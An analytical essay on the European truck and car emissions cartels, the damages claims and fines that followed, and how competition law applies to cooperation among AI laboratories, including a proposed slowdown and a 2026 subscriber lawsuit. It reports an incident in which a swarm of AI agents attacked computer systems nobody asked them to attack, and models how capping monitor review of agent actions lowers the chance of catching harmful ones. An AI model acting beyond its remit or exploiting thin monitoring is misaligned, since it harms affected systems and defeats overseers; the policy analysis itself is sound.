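CDC also sought damages because cleaner trucks had come to market late. In some countries, tolls and road tax depend on a truck's emission class, so a haulier with an older model pays more. CDC said its clients had lost money on fuel, insurance and financing too, and provisionally put the loss at €6.7 million. That is just over €200 for each of the roughly 32,400 purchases the two sides had examined by late 2025.

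To win damages for delay, a buyer has to establish several things in turn:

1. The date on which the maker would have launched the cleaner truck without the agreement.
2. That the buyer would have chosen it then, although cheaper trucks of the older standard were still on sale.
3. How much the buyer would have saved on tolls and fuel, after paying the higher price.
4. That the buyer did not pass the extra costs on to customers.

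Suppose a cleaner truck costs €5,000 more and saves 3 cents in tolls per kilometre (again, the figures are invented). A haulier that drives 60,000 km a year on toll roads and keeps its trucks for five years saves €9,000, so a delay that forces it to buy the older model costs it €4,000. A haulier that drives half as far on toll roads saves only €4,500, so it would have bought the older truck anyway and has lost nothing. The average loss across all hauliers is therefore weak evidence of what any one of them lost.

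The Amsterdam court rejected the claim because CDC had not substantiated it. Harrington and Schinkel's theory was about prices and did not cover delay. CDC's calculations followed no proven method and depended on assumptions about when each technology was ready, when its clients would have replaced their trucks, and how far and on which roads they drove.

The court also doubted that the makers had kept to the agreements. The makers submitted a list of launch dates, and CDC submitted the earliest sale it could find in its own data for each kind of truck. Both showed that dates differed from maker to maker. With a few exceptions, such as Renault and Iveco with Euro IV, the trucks had arrived before the law required them. All the makers had introduced Euro V early. The court concluded that the makers had made the agreements on Euro III and Euro IV, but that CDC had not shown that the makers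 carried out those agreements.

This is fair evidence that the Euro III agreement did not work, since the makers had promised to wait for the legal deadline. It is much weaker evidence about Euro IV, because the General Court found that the makers had agreed on a start date of September 2004, more than a year before the legal deadline. A truck launched that autumn would have matched the agreed date despite being ahead of the legal one. The Amsterdam court quoted the settlement decision's vaguer account and compared the launches with the legal deadlines.

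CDC argued that the makers had developed the technology much earlier, and pointed to launches in the United States. The calculation of the loss failed in any case, so the court did not decide whether this was true or whether there had been a delay.

CDC argued last that the makers had also agreed on how to pass the cost of cleaner engines on to buyers. The court replied that the 7% already covered this, which may be only partly true. Schinkel and Huberts's regression treated a truck's emission standard as one of the features that explain its price. Makers sold almost all Euro III trucks during the cartel, so there were few later ones to compare them with. If the makers had inflated the charge for Euro III, the regression could have counted some of the excess as the normal price of a better engine.

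The people who breathed the exhaust were not among the claimants. EU law lets anyone claim compensation for harm that a cartel caused, but someone with asthma would have to prove that trucks would have been cleaner without the agreement, and that the extra NOx from those trucks, rather than pollution from other traffic, had caused the illness.

### Claims over the AdBlue tanks

Car buyers face similar difficulties. Wolters Kluwer noted in 2021 that the Commission's decision allowed buyers to claim damages, and that Daimler's immunity would do little to protect it from such claims. Buyers would not have to prove that the agreement was illegal, because the decision already does. But the carmakers did not fix prices, never fitted the small tanks they had agreed on, and may have left buyers slightly better off by saving luggage space. A buyer would have to show what a car with a bigger tank would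 have been worth to them.

In the United States, drivers and dealers brought class actions accusing the German carmakers of a much wider conspiracy to limit innovation. A federal judge in San Francisco dismissed them in 2020, before trial. The Commission's decision came the following year and covered only cars sold in Europe.

### Whether the fines deter

On the day of the settlement, Transport & Environment estimated that the truck fine came to about €850 per vehicle. It assumed that makers sold 350,000 trucks a year in the EU, or about five million over fourteen years. It then excluded MAN, Scania and the lightest trucks, which left an estimated 3.5 million sold by the four fined companies. It concluded that even a modest overcharge would have made the cartel profitable.

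The estimate is rough and leaves out Scania's fine and all damages, but the later court rulings are consistent with its conclusion. If a truck cost €100,000 (an invented price), a fine of €850 would be less than 1% of the price, while the lowest overcharge in the three rulings is 5%. The fine also came years after the sales, so at 4% interest, a maker could have covered €850 in 2016 by setting aside about €530 in 2004.

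Damages could make the cartel not worth joining, but only if many buyers sue. At the Amsterdam rate of 7%, the overcharge on a €100,000 truck is €7,000. If every buyer recovered all of it, a maker that was caught would lose €7,850 per truck, including the fine. Even then, the cartel would have been worth joining unless the makers had put the chance of discovery above 89%. The Amsterdam and Munich claims together cover about 100,000 trucks, or 2% of those sold. Buyers have also sued in other countries, including Spain and Portugal. This calculation leaves out interest on the damages, legal costs and sales lost because of higher prices, all of which make a cartel less attractive.

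The car fines look larger when compared with the gains from the agreement. Alé-Chilet and colleagues estimated that it raised the three groups' profits by €0.20 billion to €0.41 billion. Without any reduction for informing, the three would have paid about €2.1 billion in total. A fine of that size should have deterred them if they thought the chance of discovery was more than 10% to 20%. But with no earlier case of this kind, they could hardly have predicted how large the fine would be.

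One investigation seems to have done little to end other agreements. Daimler kept coordinating tank sizes for more than three years after inspectors searched truck makers' offices in January 2011. The recycling agreement, which Daimler also joined, lasted until September 2017, more than a year after the record fine on truck makers.

The threat of fines encouraged companies to inform on each other. Daimler revealed the tank agreement and, as Mercedes-Benz, the recycling cartel. Euronews (2025) reported that Ford and Mitsubishi also had their fines reduced under the leniency rules in the recycling case. A company has less reason to join a cartel if it expects its partners to confess. But in the two diesel cases, the truck agreement had run for more than thirteen years before any company confessed, and the car agreement had already ended.

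## Agreements among AI laboratories and the competition law that applies to them

In September 2026 the leaders of several AI laboratories, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, said publicly that the industry should slow down. Within a week, four of the laboratories' customers had sued under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the law the American government had used against its carmakers in 1969. Until then the laboratories had mostly cooperated in less contentious ways, by warning each other about security problems and making similar promises to governments.

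### What the laboratories tell each other

AI laboratories cooperate mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. All members have signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability, according to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Sharing is voluntary, and the forum spent about a year working with the members' experts and lawyers to decide what the sharing would cover.

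The members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. They may report, for example, a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards, or data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the data a model learns from. A laboratory that discovers such an attack can warn the others before someone tries it on their models.

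The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They have also used the agreement to prepare guidance on biology or cybersecurity questions that could come from a researcher or an attacker. The forum says its legal and technical arrangements ensure compliance with antitrust law (the American term for competition law).

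A laboratory that warns its rivals about a jailbreak reveals almost nothing about its plans. Information about capabilities is more sensitive. If a laboratory reports that its unreleased model can break into a bank's network unaided, its rivals learn of a danger, but also what the laboratory's next product can do and whether they are behind. In an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum describes another option, in which a developer briefs a government agency on a new capability or early test results. Rivals learn nothing from such a briefing unless the agency shares the information.

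Laboratories also have a commercial reason to cooperate against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The AI Report's *Frontier AI Leaders Unite Against Model Copying by Chinese Competitors* says the copy can reach 80% to 90% of the original's performance with far less computing power, which speeds up price competition. Laboratories that tell each other how to recognise large-scale copying are protecting their own work. If they agreed on which customers to cut off, or on what to charge for bulk access, they would be restricting competition between themselves, and the price pressure from cheap copies would look like a motive.

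### Promises to governments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework defining the level at which it would consider risks intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The companies did not adopt a common level, so each could set its own.

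The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more detailed. Companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models must assess severe risks and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Elon Musk's xAI, the forerunner of SpaceXAI, signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

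On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

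In all three arrangements, companies accept similar duties to a government or the public about how each runs its own business. Such duties are much safer under competition law than duties that rivals owe each other. But a government's involvement does not protect any separate agreements the companies make with each other.

### Clauses that depend on a rival

Several laboratories have reserved the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without them. OpenAI wrote in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework that it "may adjust" its requirements in that case. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and would keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

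Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that some safeguards do little for society unless everyone uses them, so its own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt them too. Anthropic's October 2024 policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it separated the steps it would take alone from those it recommended for the whole industry. In its February 2025 framework, Meta considered whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a rival's release of an equally capable model could lower the risk Meta assigned to its own.

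In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it.

None of these clauses is an agreement in law. Section 1 and Article 101 apply only when at least two companies coordinate. Publishing such a clause involves no promise between a laboratory and its rivals, just as a shop makes no agreement with its competitors by advertising that it will match their prices. Under these clauses, one laboratory's decision to relax its safeguards could still give the next a reason to do so, setting off a chain reaction.

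A public statement becomes riskier when it invites an answer. "We will hold back if you do" reads like an offer, and a rival can accept it without signing anything. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, demanding that they impose minimum ticket prices on competing cinemas. The letter named all eight, so each knew that the others had received the same demand. The distributors largely complied, and the Supreme Court allowed the inference that they had agreed with each other.

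But rivals may also do the same thing for their own reasons. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that similar behaviour is not enough to start a case; a complaint must also contain facts that suggest an actual agreement. European law requires less than an agreement, and even public announcements can count. In 2016 the Commission accepted promises from container shipping lines to change how they announced future price increases, because it was concerned that the announcements helped them coordinate.

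### The proposal to slow down

On 12 September 2026 the head of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that gave two reasons for slowing AI development (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about that summer. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

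The essay proposed three steps:

1. Each laboratory gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this alone.
2. Laboratories in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Competition law may forbid the second step. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He also wrote that coordinating their pace would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company that slows down alone may lose customers to faster rivals, so it wants them to slow down too. A lawyer for the customers would cite Amodei's sentence as evidence that the agreement protected the companies from competition.

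In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) report that OpenAI's Sam Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. He wrote that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because monitoring models and documenting the case that they are safe have significant costs.

If each laboratory spends three months testing a model before release because it thinks the risk requires it, progress slows without any agreement. If the laboratories agree on three months, or on a maximum rate of improvement, they have given up part of their freedom to compete. Altman's remark about costs fits the case without an agreement, while Amodei's second step fits the case with one.

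Amodei wanted the government to mediate the laboratories' discussions "or at least enable" them with a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

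### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* in a federal court in California on 18 September. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to improve their competing products more slowly, which would make a subscription worth less. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide and are asking for an injunction and three times their losses.

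The plaintiffs, who have no leaked emails or minutes, built the complaint from public statements and press reports. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance, and say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They also argue that the companies showed they knew the risk when they discussed a waiver and then went ahead without one. Stan notes that the plaintiffs do not claim the safety concerns are fake.

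The public statements show that the leaders liked the idea of slowing down. They are weaker evidence that the leaders committed to it, because the statements quoted in the press include no rate, date or model that anyone agreed to hold back. The remark about a waiver also supports the inference that they made no commitment, because a chief executive who says publicly that certain conversations would need legal permission may be explaining why they have not taken place.

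Lehane's confirmation is more useful to the plaintiffs because it shows private contact between three of the four companies. The plaintiffs would have a much stronger case if those three discussed when each would release its next model than if they compared methods for monitoring AI agents, which resembles work the Frontier Model Forum already does. The plaintiffs could demand documents to find out what was discussed, but they would normally first have to persuade the judge not to dismiss the complaint.

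Claimants would also have to show harm. Suppose that a subscriber pays $240 a year and an agreement delays an improvement by three months (the figures are invented). The subscriber has lost the value of the improvement for those three months. That loss is hard to measure because the price did not change and a model released earlier might have been less reliable. Hauliers had similar trouble proving what late truck engines had cost them.

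### Safety as a defence in American law

American courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, without examining their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. An agreement among AI laboratories on a shared test would almost certainly fall under the rule of reason. But the subscribers' lawyers can argue that an agreement to slow down is a plain limit on output and should be condemned without that weighing.

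Even under the rule of reason, an agreement can be justified only by its benefits to competition. The leading case is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees until a client had chosen one of them. The society argued that if engineers competed on price, they would cut corners and put up dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider this argument, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and a court could not exempt an industry in which competition seemed harmful. In 1986 the court rejected a similar argument from dentists in Indiana, who had jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers and said this protected patients from bad decisions about their treatment.

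The usual argument for pacing, which resembles the engineers', is that competition drives laboratories to release models before they are safe, so the laboratories should compete less. Amodei writes of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". Under the 1978 decision, a court cannot accept this argument as a defence, however persuasive the evidence.

Laboratories can still defend cooperation that makes the market work better. They could argue, for example, that a common test lets buyers compare how well models resist attack, or that sharing jailbreaks gives every customer a safer product. They would have to show that the cooperation restricts competition no more than necessary. A common test would probably meet that requirement, but a common limit on progress would be much harder to defend, since its purpose is to make products improve more slowly.

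One of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) applied the 1978 decision to AI, warning that if courts let safety outweigh harm to competition, companies would soon ask them to weigh many other social aims as well.

### The position in Europe

Article 101 applies to American laboratories if their agreement affects competition in the EU. The Commission could treat an agreement to limit the pace of AI development as a restriction by object, as it did with the carmakers' agreement on the size of AdBlue tanks.

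Unlike the Sherman Act, Article 101 has a written exemption, which can take account of benefits to society that the product's own consumers share. Preventing a large cyberattack could count as such a benefit, because the people who use AI models would be among the victims.

The laboratories would still have to prove that their agreement reduced the risk, that nothing less restrictive would have done so, and that enough competition remained. The last point would be hard to prove if every leading laboratory took part, because customers choose models largely for their capabilities. A minimum standard that any company may join or exceed is more likely to be allowed, and the Commission accepted joint specifications in its 2021 letter to the carmakers partly for that reason.

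### Legal protection that already exists

From 2000, American companies could consult federal guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines included "safety zones" in which the authorities would not normally object. One covered groups with no more than 20% of a market, and another covered joint research when at least three independent research efforts remained outside the group. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying the text no longer reliably reflected the case law, and told companies to consult the statutes and court decisions instead. The four companies in the *Buist* case would probably have fallen outside the safety zones anyway, but the withdrawal left them without the guidelines' explanation of how officials would analyse their plans.

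A 1984 statute, now called the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, still protects joint research. Courts must judge a research venture under the rule of reason. If its members notify the authorities within 90 days of signing, they also owe only the plaintiffs' actual losses if they are found liable, instead of three times that amount. If a venture unlawfully cost 10 million subscribers $20 each (invented figures), its members would owe $200 million instead of $600 million, before interest and legal costs.

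The Act would suit a joint laboratory for testing safeguards but would be of little use for an agreement to slow development, because its definition of a venture generally excludes agreements that restrict the members' other research. In 2004 Congress gave similar protection to organisations that set technical standards, but not to the companies that take part in them.

Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter or the Federal Trade Commission for an advisory opinion on a particular plan. They learn how the agency regards the plan, but customers and states can still sue. A letter would not have blocked the *Buist* lawsuit, although it might have helped the companies defend themselves.

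The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection by letting the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence. Companies that follow an approved agreement can use it as a defence against antitrust claims, including private ones. The attorney general must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. A voluntary accord signed at the White House provides this defence only if officials have also followed the Act's procedure.

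In July 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, backed a bill with a narrow antitrust exemption for laboratories that share threat information, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. When the subscribers sued in September, they pointed out that Congress had enacted no exemption.

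| Protection | Against private lawsuits | Could it cover an agreed slowdown? |
|---|---|---|
| Research-venture statute | Limits damages to the actual loss | Generally not, since it excludes restrictions on members' other research |
| Business review letter or advisory opinion | None | Only if officials were willing to approve one |
| Agreement under the Defense Production Act | A full defence for conduct that follows the agreement | Possibly, if the government sponsored it for national defence |
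| Proposed exemption for threat information | Depends on the final text | No, if it covers only threat information |

The proposed exemption is narrower than the waiver Amodei asked for, if his "safety conversations" were to include limits on progress. It would mostly confirm that exchanges like those in the Frontier Model Forum are legal. Congress set a precedent in 2015, when it temporarily exempted companies that exchanged technical information about cyberattacks. A year earlier, the two antitrust authorities had said such exchanges were unlikely to break the law.

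### The argument over an exemption

Lawyers were discussing the conflict between AI safety and competition law well before the laboratories talked of slowing down. In the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology* in 2021, Hua and Belfield sorted fourteen proposed forms of cooperation between AI companies and examined them under EU competition law. They found that several could raise concerns and suggested ways to reduce the risk. Felstead argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter laboratories from testing jointly, sharing information and pooling resources, even when these are clearly beneficial.

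Others think laboratories already have enough freedom. Miller argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes, with different degrees of protection and oversight, give them more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce article opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the authorities. One stressed that officials would have to answer requests promptly. Another proposed a standard-setting organisation, and a third preferred that the government regulate AI before harm occurs. At least one thought any explicit coordination would need an exemption or guidance, to avoid a slippery slope.

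The laboratories' own conduct supports the view that competition law leaves them room to cooperate. They have shared jailbreaks since 2025, and OpenAI worked with two rivals for weeks without any waiver. Legal caution may have slowed them, since the forum took about a year to define what members could share, but it did not stop them. If the law deters anything important, it is probably discussion of the pace of development. Whether that is a flaw depends on whether companies should be deciding the pace together.

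Critics oppose waiving antitrust law for AI laboratories that agree to slow down. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian laboratory Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies from one country would set the limits for everyone "behind an antitrust waiver", Huamani and Chan reported. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the AI race when its chief executive proposed slowing the race down. A leader benefits when everyone slows down, because its rivals have less chance to catch up. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption "a ruse".

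That accusation is hard to prove, and an agreement could entrench the leading companies even if their fears were sincere. An expert quoted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce described a history of "industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". In one such case, makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical cables, tried to keep plastic conduit out of an influential American fire-safety code by recruiting people to join the association that wrote it and paying for them to attend the meeting and vote. The association rejected plastic conduit, and in 1988 the Supreme Court let a damages award against one of the steel makers stand. Plastic may have carried real fire risks, but companies that sold steel should not have controlled the vote.

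Legislation could slow development without an agreement between companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed a law with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and described the steps Anthropic was already taking as "voluntary and unilateral". A laboratory does not need its rivals' consent to obey a legal speed limit, and American law generally protects companies that lobby together for one, even if the limit would benefit them commercially. But they must not impose the limit by private agreement while they wait for Congress.

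## Which agreements among AI laboratories would work like the emissions cartels

The truck and car makers agreed to hold back equipment that protected people who had not bought their vehicles. AI laboratories could do the same with safeguards, which cost money, delay releases and sometimes annoy customers. Each of the four hypothetical clauses below copies the mechanism of an earlier case, and each could appear in a technical document whose writers did not think they were forming a cartel.

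### Four clauses that would hold safeguards back

AI laboratories might copy the truck makers' Euro III promise by agreeing that none of them will require proof of identity for advanced biology questions before 1 January 2028. Identity checks would make it harder to get anonymous help with a biological weapon, but they would also drive away some honest customers. The agreement would most benefit laboratories that had not built the checks, because no rival could advertise them or show regulators that they work. Any laboratory that had the checks ready would give up a head start, but it would not lose customers to rivals that didn't require identification.

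Outsiders would see only that every laboratory introduced the checks in the same week, which could also happen because of a new law or because laboratories copied one another. An investigator would need to know when each laboratory's checks had passed its own tests and why it had left them switched off. Such dates were hard to establish for truck engines, but software developers normally keep a dated record of every version.

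The size of the AdBlue tank limited how much a car could clean its exhaust between refills, and a cap on monitoring would similarly limit how many of its AI agents' actions a laboratory could check. Suppose laboratories agree that "automatic monitors will review no more than 2% of the actions that AI agents take on company systems". If a monitor reviews a random share s of actions and detects every harmful one it reviews, its chance of catching an agent that takes n harmful actions is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

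| Share of actions reviewed | Agent takes 1 harmful action | 10 harmful actions | 50 harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 64% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 99% |

Every member would save computing power. After an accident, none would look careless next to the others, which is how the penalty shrank for the carmakers. The cap would not fully determine the result, because a laboratory could use its 2% on the riskiest actions, just as a carmaker with a cleaner engine could manage with less AdBlue.

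A car buyer can look up the size of an AdBlue tank, but an AI laboratory's customers cannot see how much of its agents' activity it reviews, so identical caps on review would not arouse suspicion. The evidence would be in the monitors' settings and in requests for more monitoring capacity that managers had refused by citing the agreed figure.

The carmakers' assumption about AdBlue consumption made a small tank look big enough. AI laboratories could make a small safety team look big enough by agreeing on an assumption about misuse, such as "For planning purposes, members will assume that one in 100,000 biology questions comes from someone who intends harm." A laboratory that receives 20 million such questions a month would prepare for 200 malicious ones. If the true rate were one in 10,000, it would receive 2,000, and a team sized for 200 could not look at the other 1,800.

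No member promises to do less under this clause, and each can say that it followed the accepted estimate. The laboratories with the most users save the most. Outsiders might notice the same figure in several published risk assessments, but this would be weak evidence of collusion because honest researchers share estimates too. Earlier drafts with higher figures would be stronger evidence, as would usage records that contradicted the estimate while members kept using it.

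The last clause copies the advertising ban in the recycling case: "Members will not publish comparisons of how well their models resist jailbreaks." The laboratory whose model resists jailbreaks least gains most from this clause, while one with a more resistant model gains only if it would rather not spend money competing to improve resistance.

This clause is the easiest of the four to notice and defeat. Outside testers can try the same jailbreaks on every released model and publish the results, whereas a car buyer could not measure recycled content. To keep the comparison secret, the members would have to forbid testers to publish, and identical bans in several laboratories' contracts would look suspicious. The clause would work better for qualities that outsiders cannot test, such as how well a laboratory protects its models from theft. Proof of the agreement might come from a written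 charter or from one member's complaint about another's publicity.

### Minimums that turn into ceilings

Each clause has a counterpart that does much less harm because any member can go further.

| Subject | Clause that holds members back | Minimum that members may exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Nobody starts before 1 January 2028 | Everyone starts by 1 January 2028, or earlier if ready |
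| Monitoring | No more than 2% of actions | At least 2% of actions |
| Misuse | Everyone plans for the agreed rate | Everyone plans for at least the rate that an outside body calculates |
| Publicity | No comparisons | Everyone publishes the result of one common test and may publish others |

The companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety, Mascellino reported. A company that adopts the accord's controls and audits still has to decide how much monitoring is enough, and the signatories could use these meetings to agree on a minimum.

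Suppose that three laboratories, each deciding alone, would review 1%, 3% and 8% of their agents' actions, an average of 4%. A minimum of 2% would raise the average to 4.3%. But customers, insurers and courts may come to regard 2% as adequate, and the most careful laboratory would then have no commercial reason to pay for four times as much review as the standard requires. If the two more careful laboratories gradually cut their review to 2%, all three would still comply, but the average would be half of what it was before the standard.

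Laboratories can drift down to a minimum standard without any agreement, so competition law might not cover it. The drift becomes collusion when they tell each other that they see no reason to do more than the minimum, as the German carmakers did about cleaning exhaust better than the law required. Pass-or-fail reports make the decline harder to see, with or without collusion, because they don't show which laboratories do more than the minimum. If each laboratory publishes its actual figure after the fact, customers can reward the more careful laboratories and outsiders can watch for results that cluster at the minimum.

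### A joint pause in releasing more capable models

A joint pause delays the product rather than the safeguard. The closest diesel equivalent would be an agreement not to sell more powerful engines until exhaust systems had caught up. Customers would be harmed as they are by any cartel that limits output, but the public might be safer.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, describes the most developed design, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed:

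1. Evaluators test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the capability and reduce the danger.
5. Work resumes once the model meets safety thresholds defined in advance.

The legal risk increases as the laboratories commit themselves more firmly. It is lowest if each decides for itself whether to pause, and highest if they sign a joint agreement. Between these, each laboratory could contract separately with the same auditor, which would run the tests and trigger the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still stop another's product.

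Laboratories will trust a pause only if they commit to it, notify each other, verify compliance and punish anyone who cheats. But those same steps would prove to a court that competitors had made an agreement.

The best argument for allowing laboratories to agree to a pause is that competition gives them too little reason to prevent harm to people who are not their customers. Customers can abandon a chatbot that gives bad answers, but the victims of an AI-run cyberattack or an engineered disease may never have bought anything from the laboratory responsible. One company cannot solve this problem by pausing alone, because its rivals would take the lead. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank focused on catastrophic risks from technology, asked every laboratory to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no laboratory paused.

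Time matters because AI capabilities are growing fast. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has found that the length of software task an AI system can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, a one-year pause would delay an eightfold increase in task length. Amodei argued that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, because today's models, unlike those of 2023, are capable enough for researchers to learn from their failures.

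But laboratories with no interest in safety would want the same pause. Suppose, using invented figures, that a laboratory earns $15 billion a year from its current models and spends $10 billion of that on training the next one, leaving a profit of $5 billion. If it alone stops training for a year and loses four-fifths of its business to rivals with newer models, it earns $3 billion. If all the laboratories stop together, customers have no newer models to switch to, so it keeps the whole $15 billion and triples its profit, whatever its reasons for joining.

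A pause may also improve safety less than promised, because laboratories elsewhere would continue. Amodei conceded that democracies can slow down only by the length of American companies' lead over companies in authoritarian countries. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, Sacks wrote, the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" (bending regulation to their own advantage) "or an election-season psyop".

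American officials have shown little sympathy for an antitrust exemption. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson as saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and an exemption. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* attributes a similar view to the administration. Huamani reported that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

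In August, before proposing the slowdown, Amodei answered the charge of self-interest by writing that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies", according to Fortune (2026). That does not refute the charge, because a rule that slows all the leading companies equally can still preserve their ranking and discourage challengers.

### Telling a sincere pause from protection for incumbents

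An outsider can judge a pause by its terms without guessing at motives, and one important term is which activities must stop. If laboratories stop only releases, they can still train better models and use them internally. Customers then get nothing new, while AI continues to speed up its own development inside the companies, the first of the two dangers that led Amodei to call for a slowdown. A pause meant to reduce that danger must also cover training and internal use.

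Agreements also differ in who has to stop. A failed safety test stops the laboratory whose model has the dangerous capability, often the leader, while laboratories with weaker models can catch up to the threshold. A common limit on the rate of progress preserves the laboratories' relative positions. Smaller companies far below the danger level should be able to continue without the members' permission, because making them pause protects the leaders from competition and does little to reduce risk.

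Another test is whether the members profit from the agreement. In the example above, a laboratory that put the $10 billion it saved into safety research would earn the same $5 billion as before. If the members instead keep the savings, or raise their prices during the pause, they are profiting as a cartel would.

The terms must also set when the pause ends. Felstead noted that Anthropic has said a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". If the laboratories answer all three questions themselves, they can prolong the pause whenever that is profitable, while an independent body that sells no models has no such reason to prolong it.

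Even if its terms are good, a private pause lets a few companies decide how much risk everyone else should bear and how long customers should wait. A law that required developers to stop at specified danger levels would deal with both that objection and the antitrust problem. Felstead calls legislation the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. The slowness of legislation is a stronger reason to prepare the tests and thresholds now than to let the companies write the rules, because they would still profit from a pause that was too long or too wide.

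Anthropic's position, or at least its emphasis, has shifted. In mid-2026 its research institute wrote that it expected the company to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did so. In November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and asked for legal speed limits instead. A speed limit is milder than a pause, but if the companies agreed on one privately, it would raise the same questions about who sets it and who profits from it.

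### Whether laboratories compete on safety

If laboratories did not compete on safety, an agreement to limit that competition would do little except ease their fear of standing out. There is some evidence that they do compete, but it is limited, and much of it comes from Anthropic.

Amodei said that, in the competition for staff, many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. Amodei asked them to tell the companies they had turned down, and after a few did, those companies became "much more interested" in the practice. Amodei added that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. The account is plausible, but it comes from Anthropic and makes the company look good, and Amodei did not name the practices.

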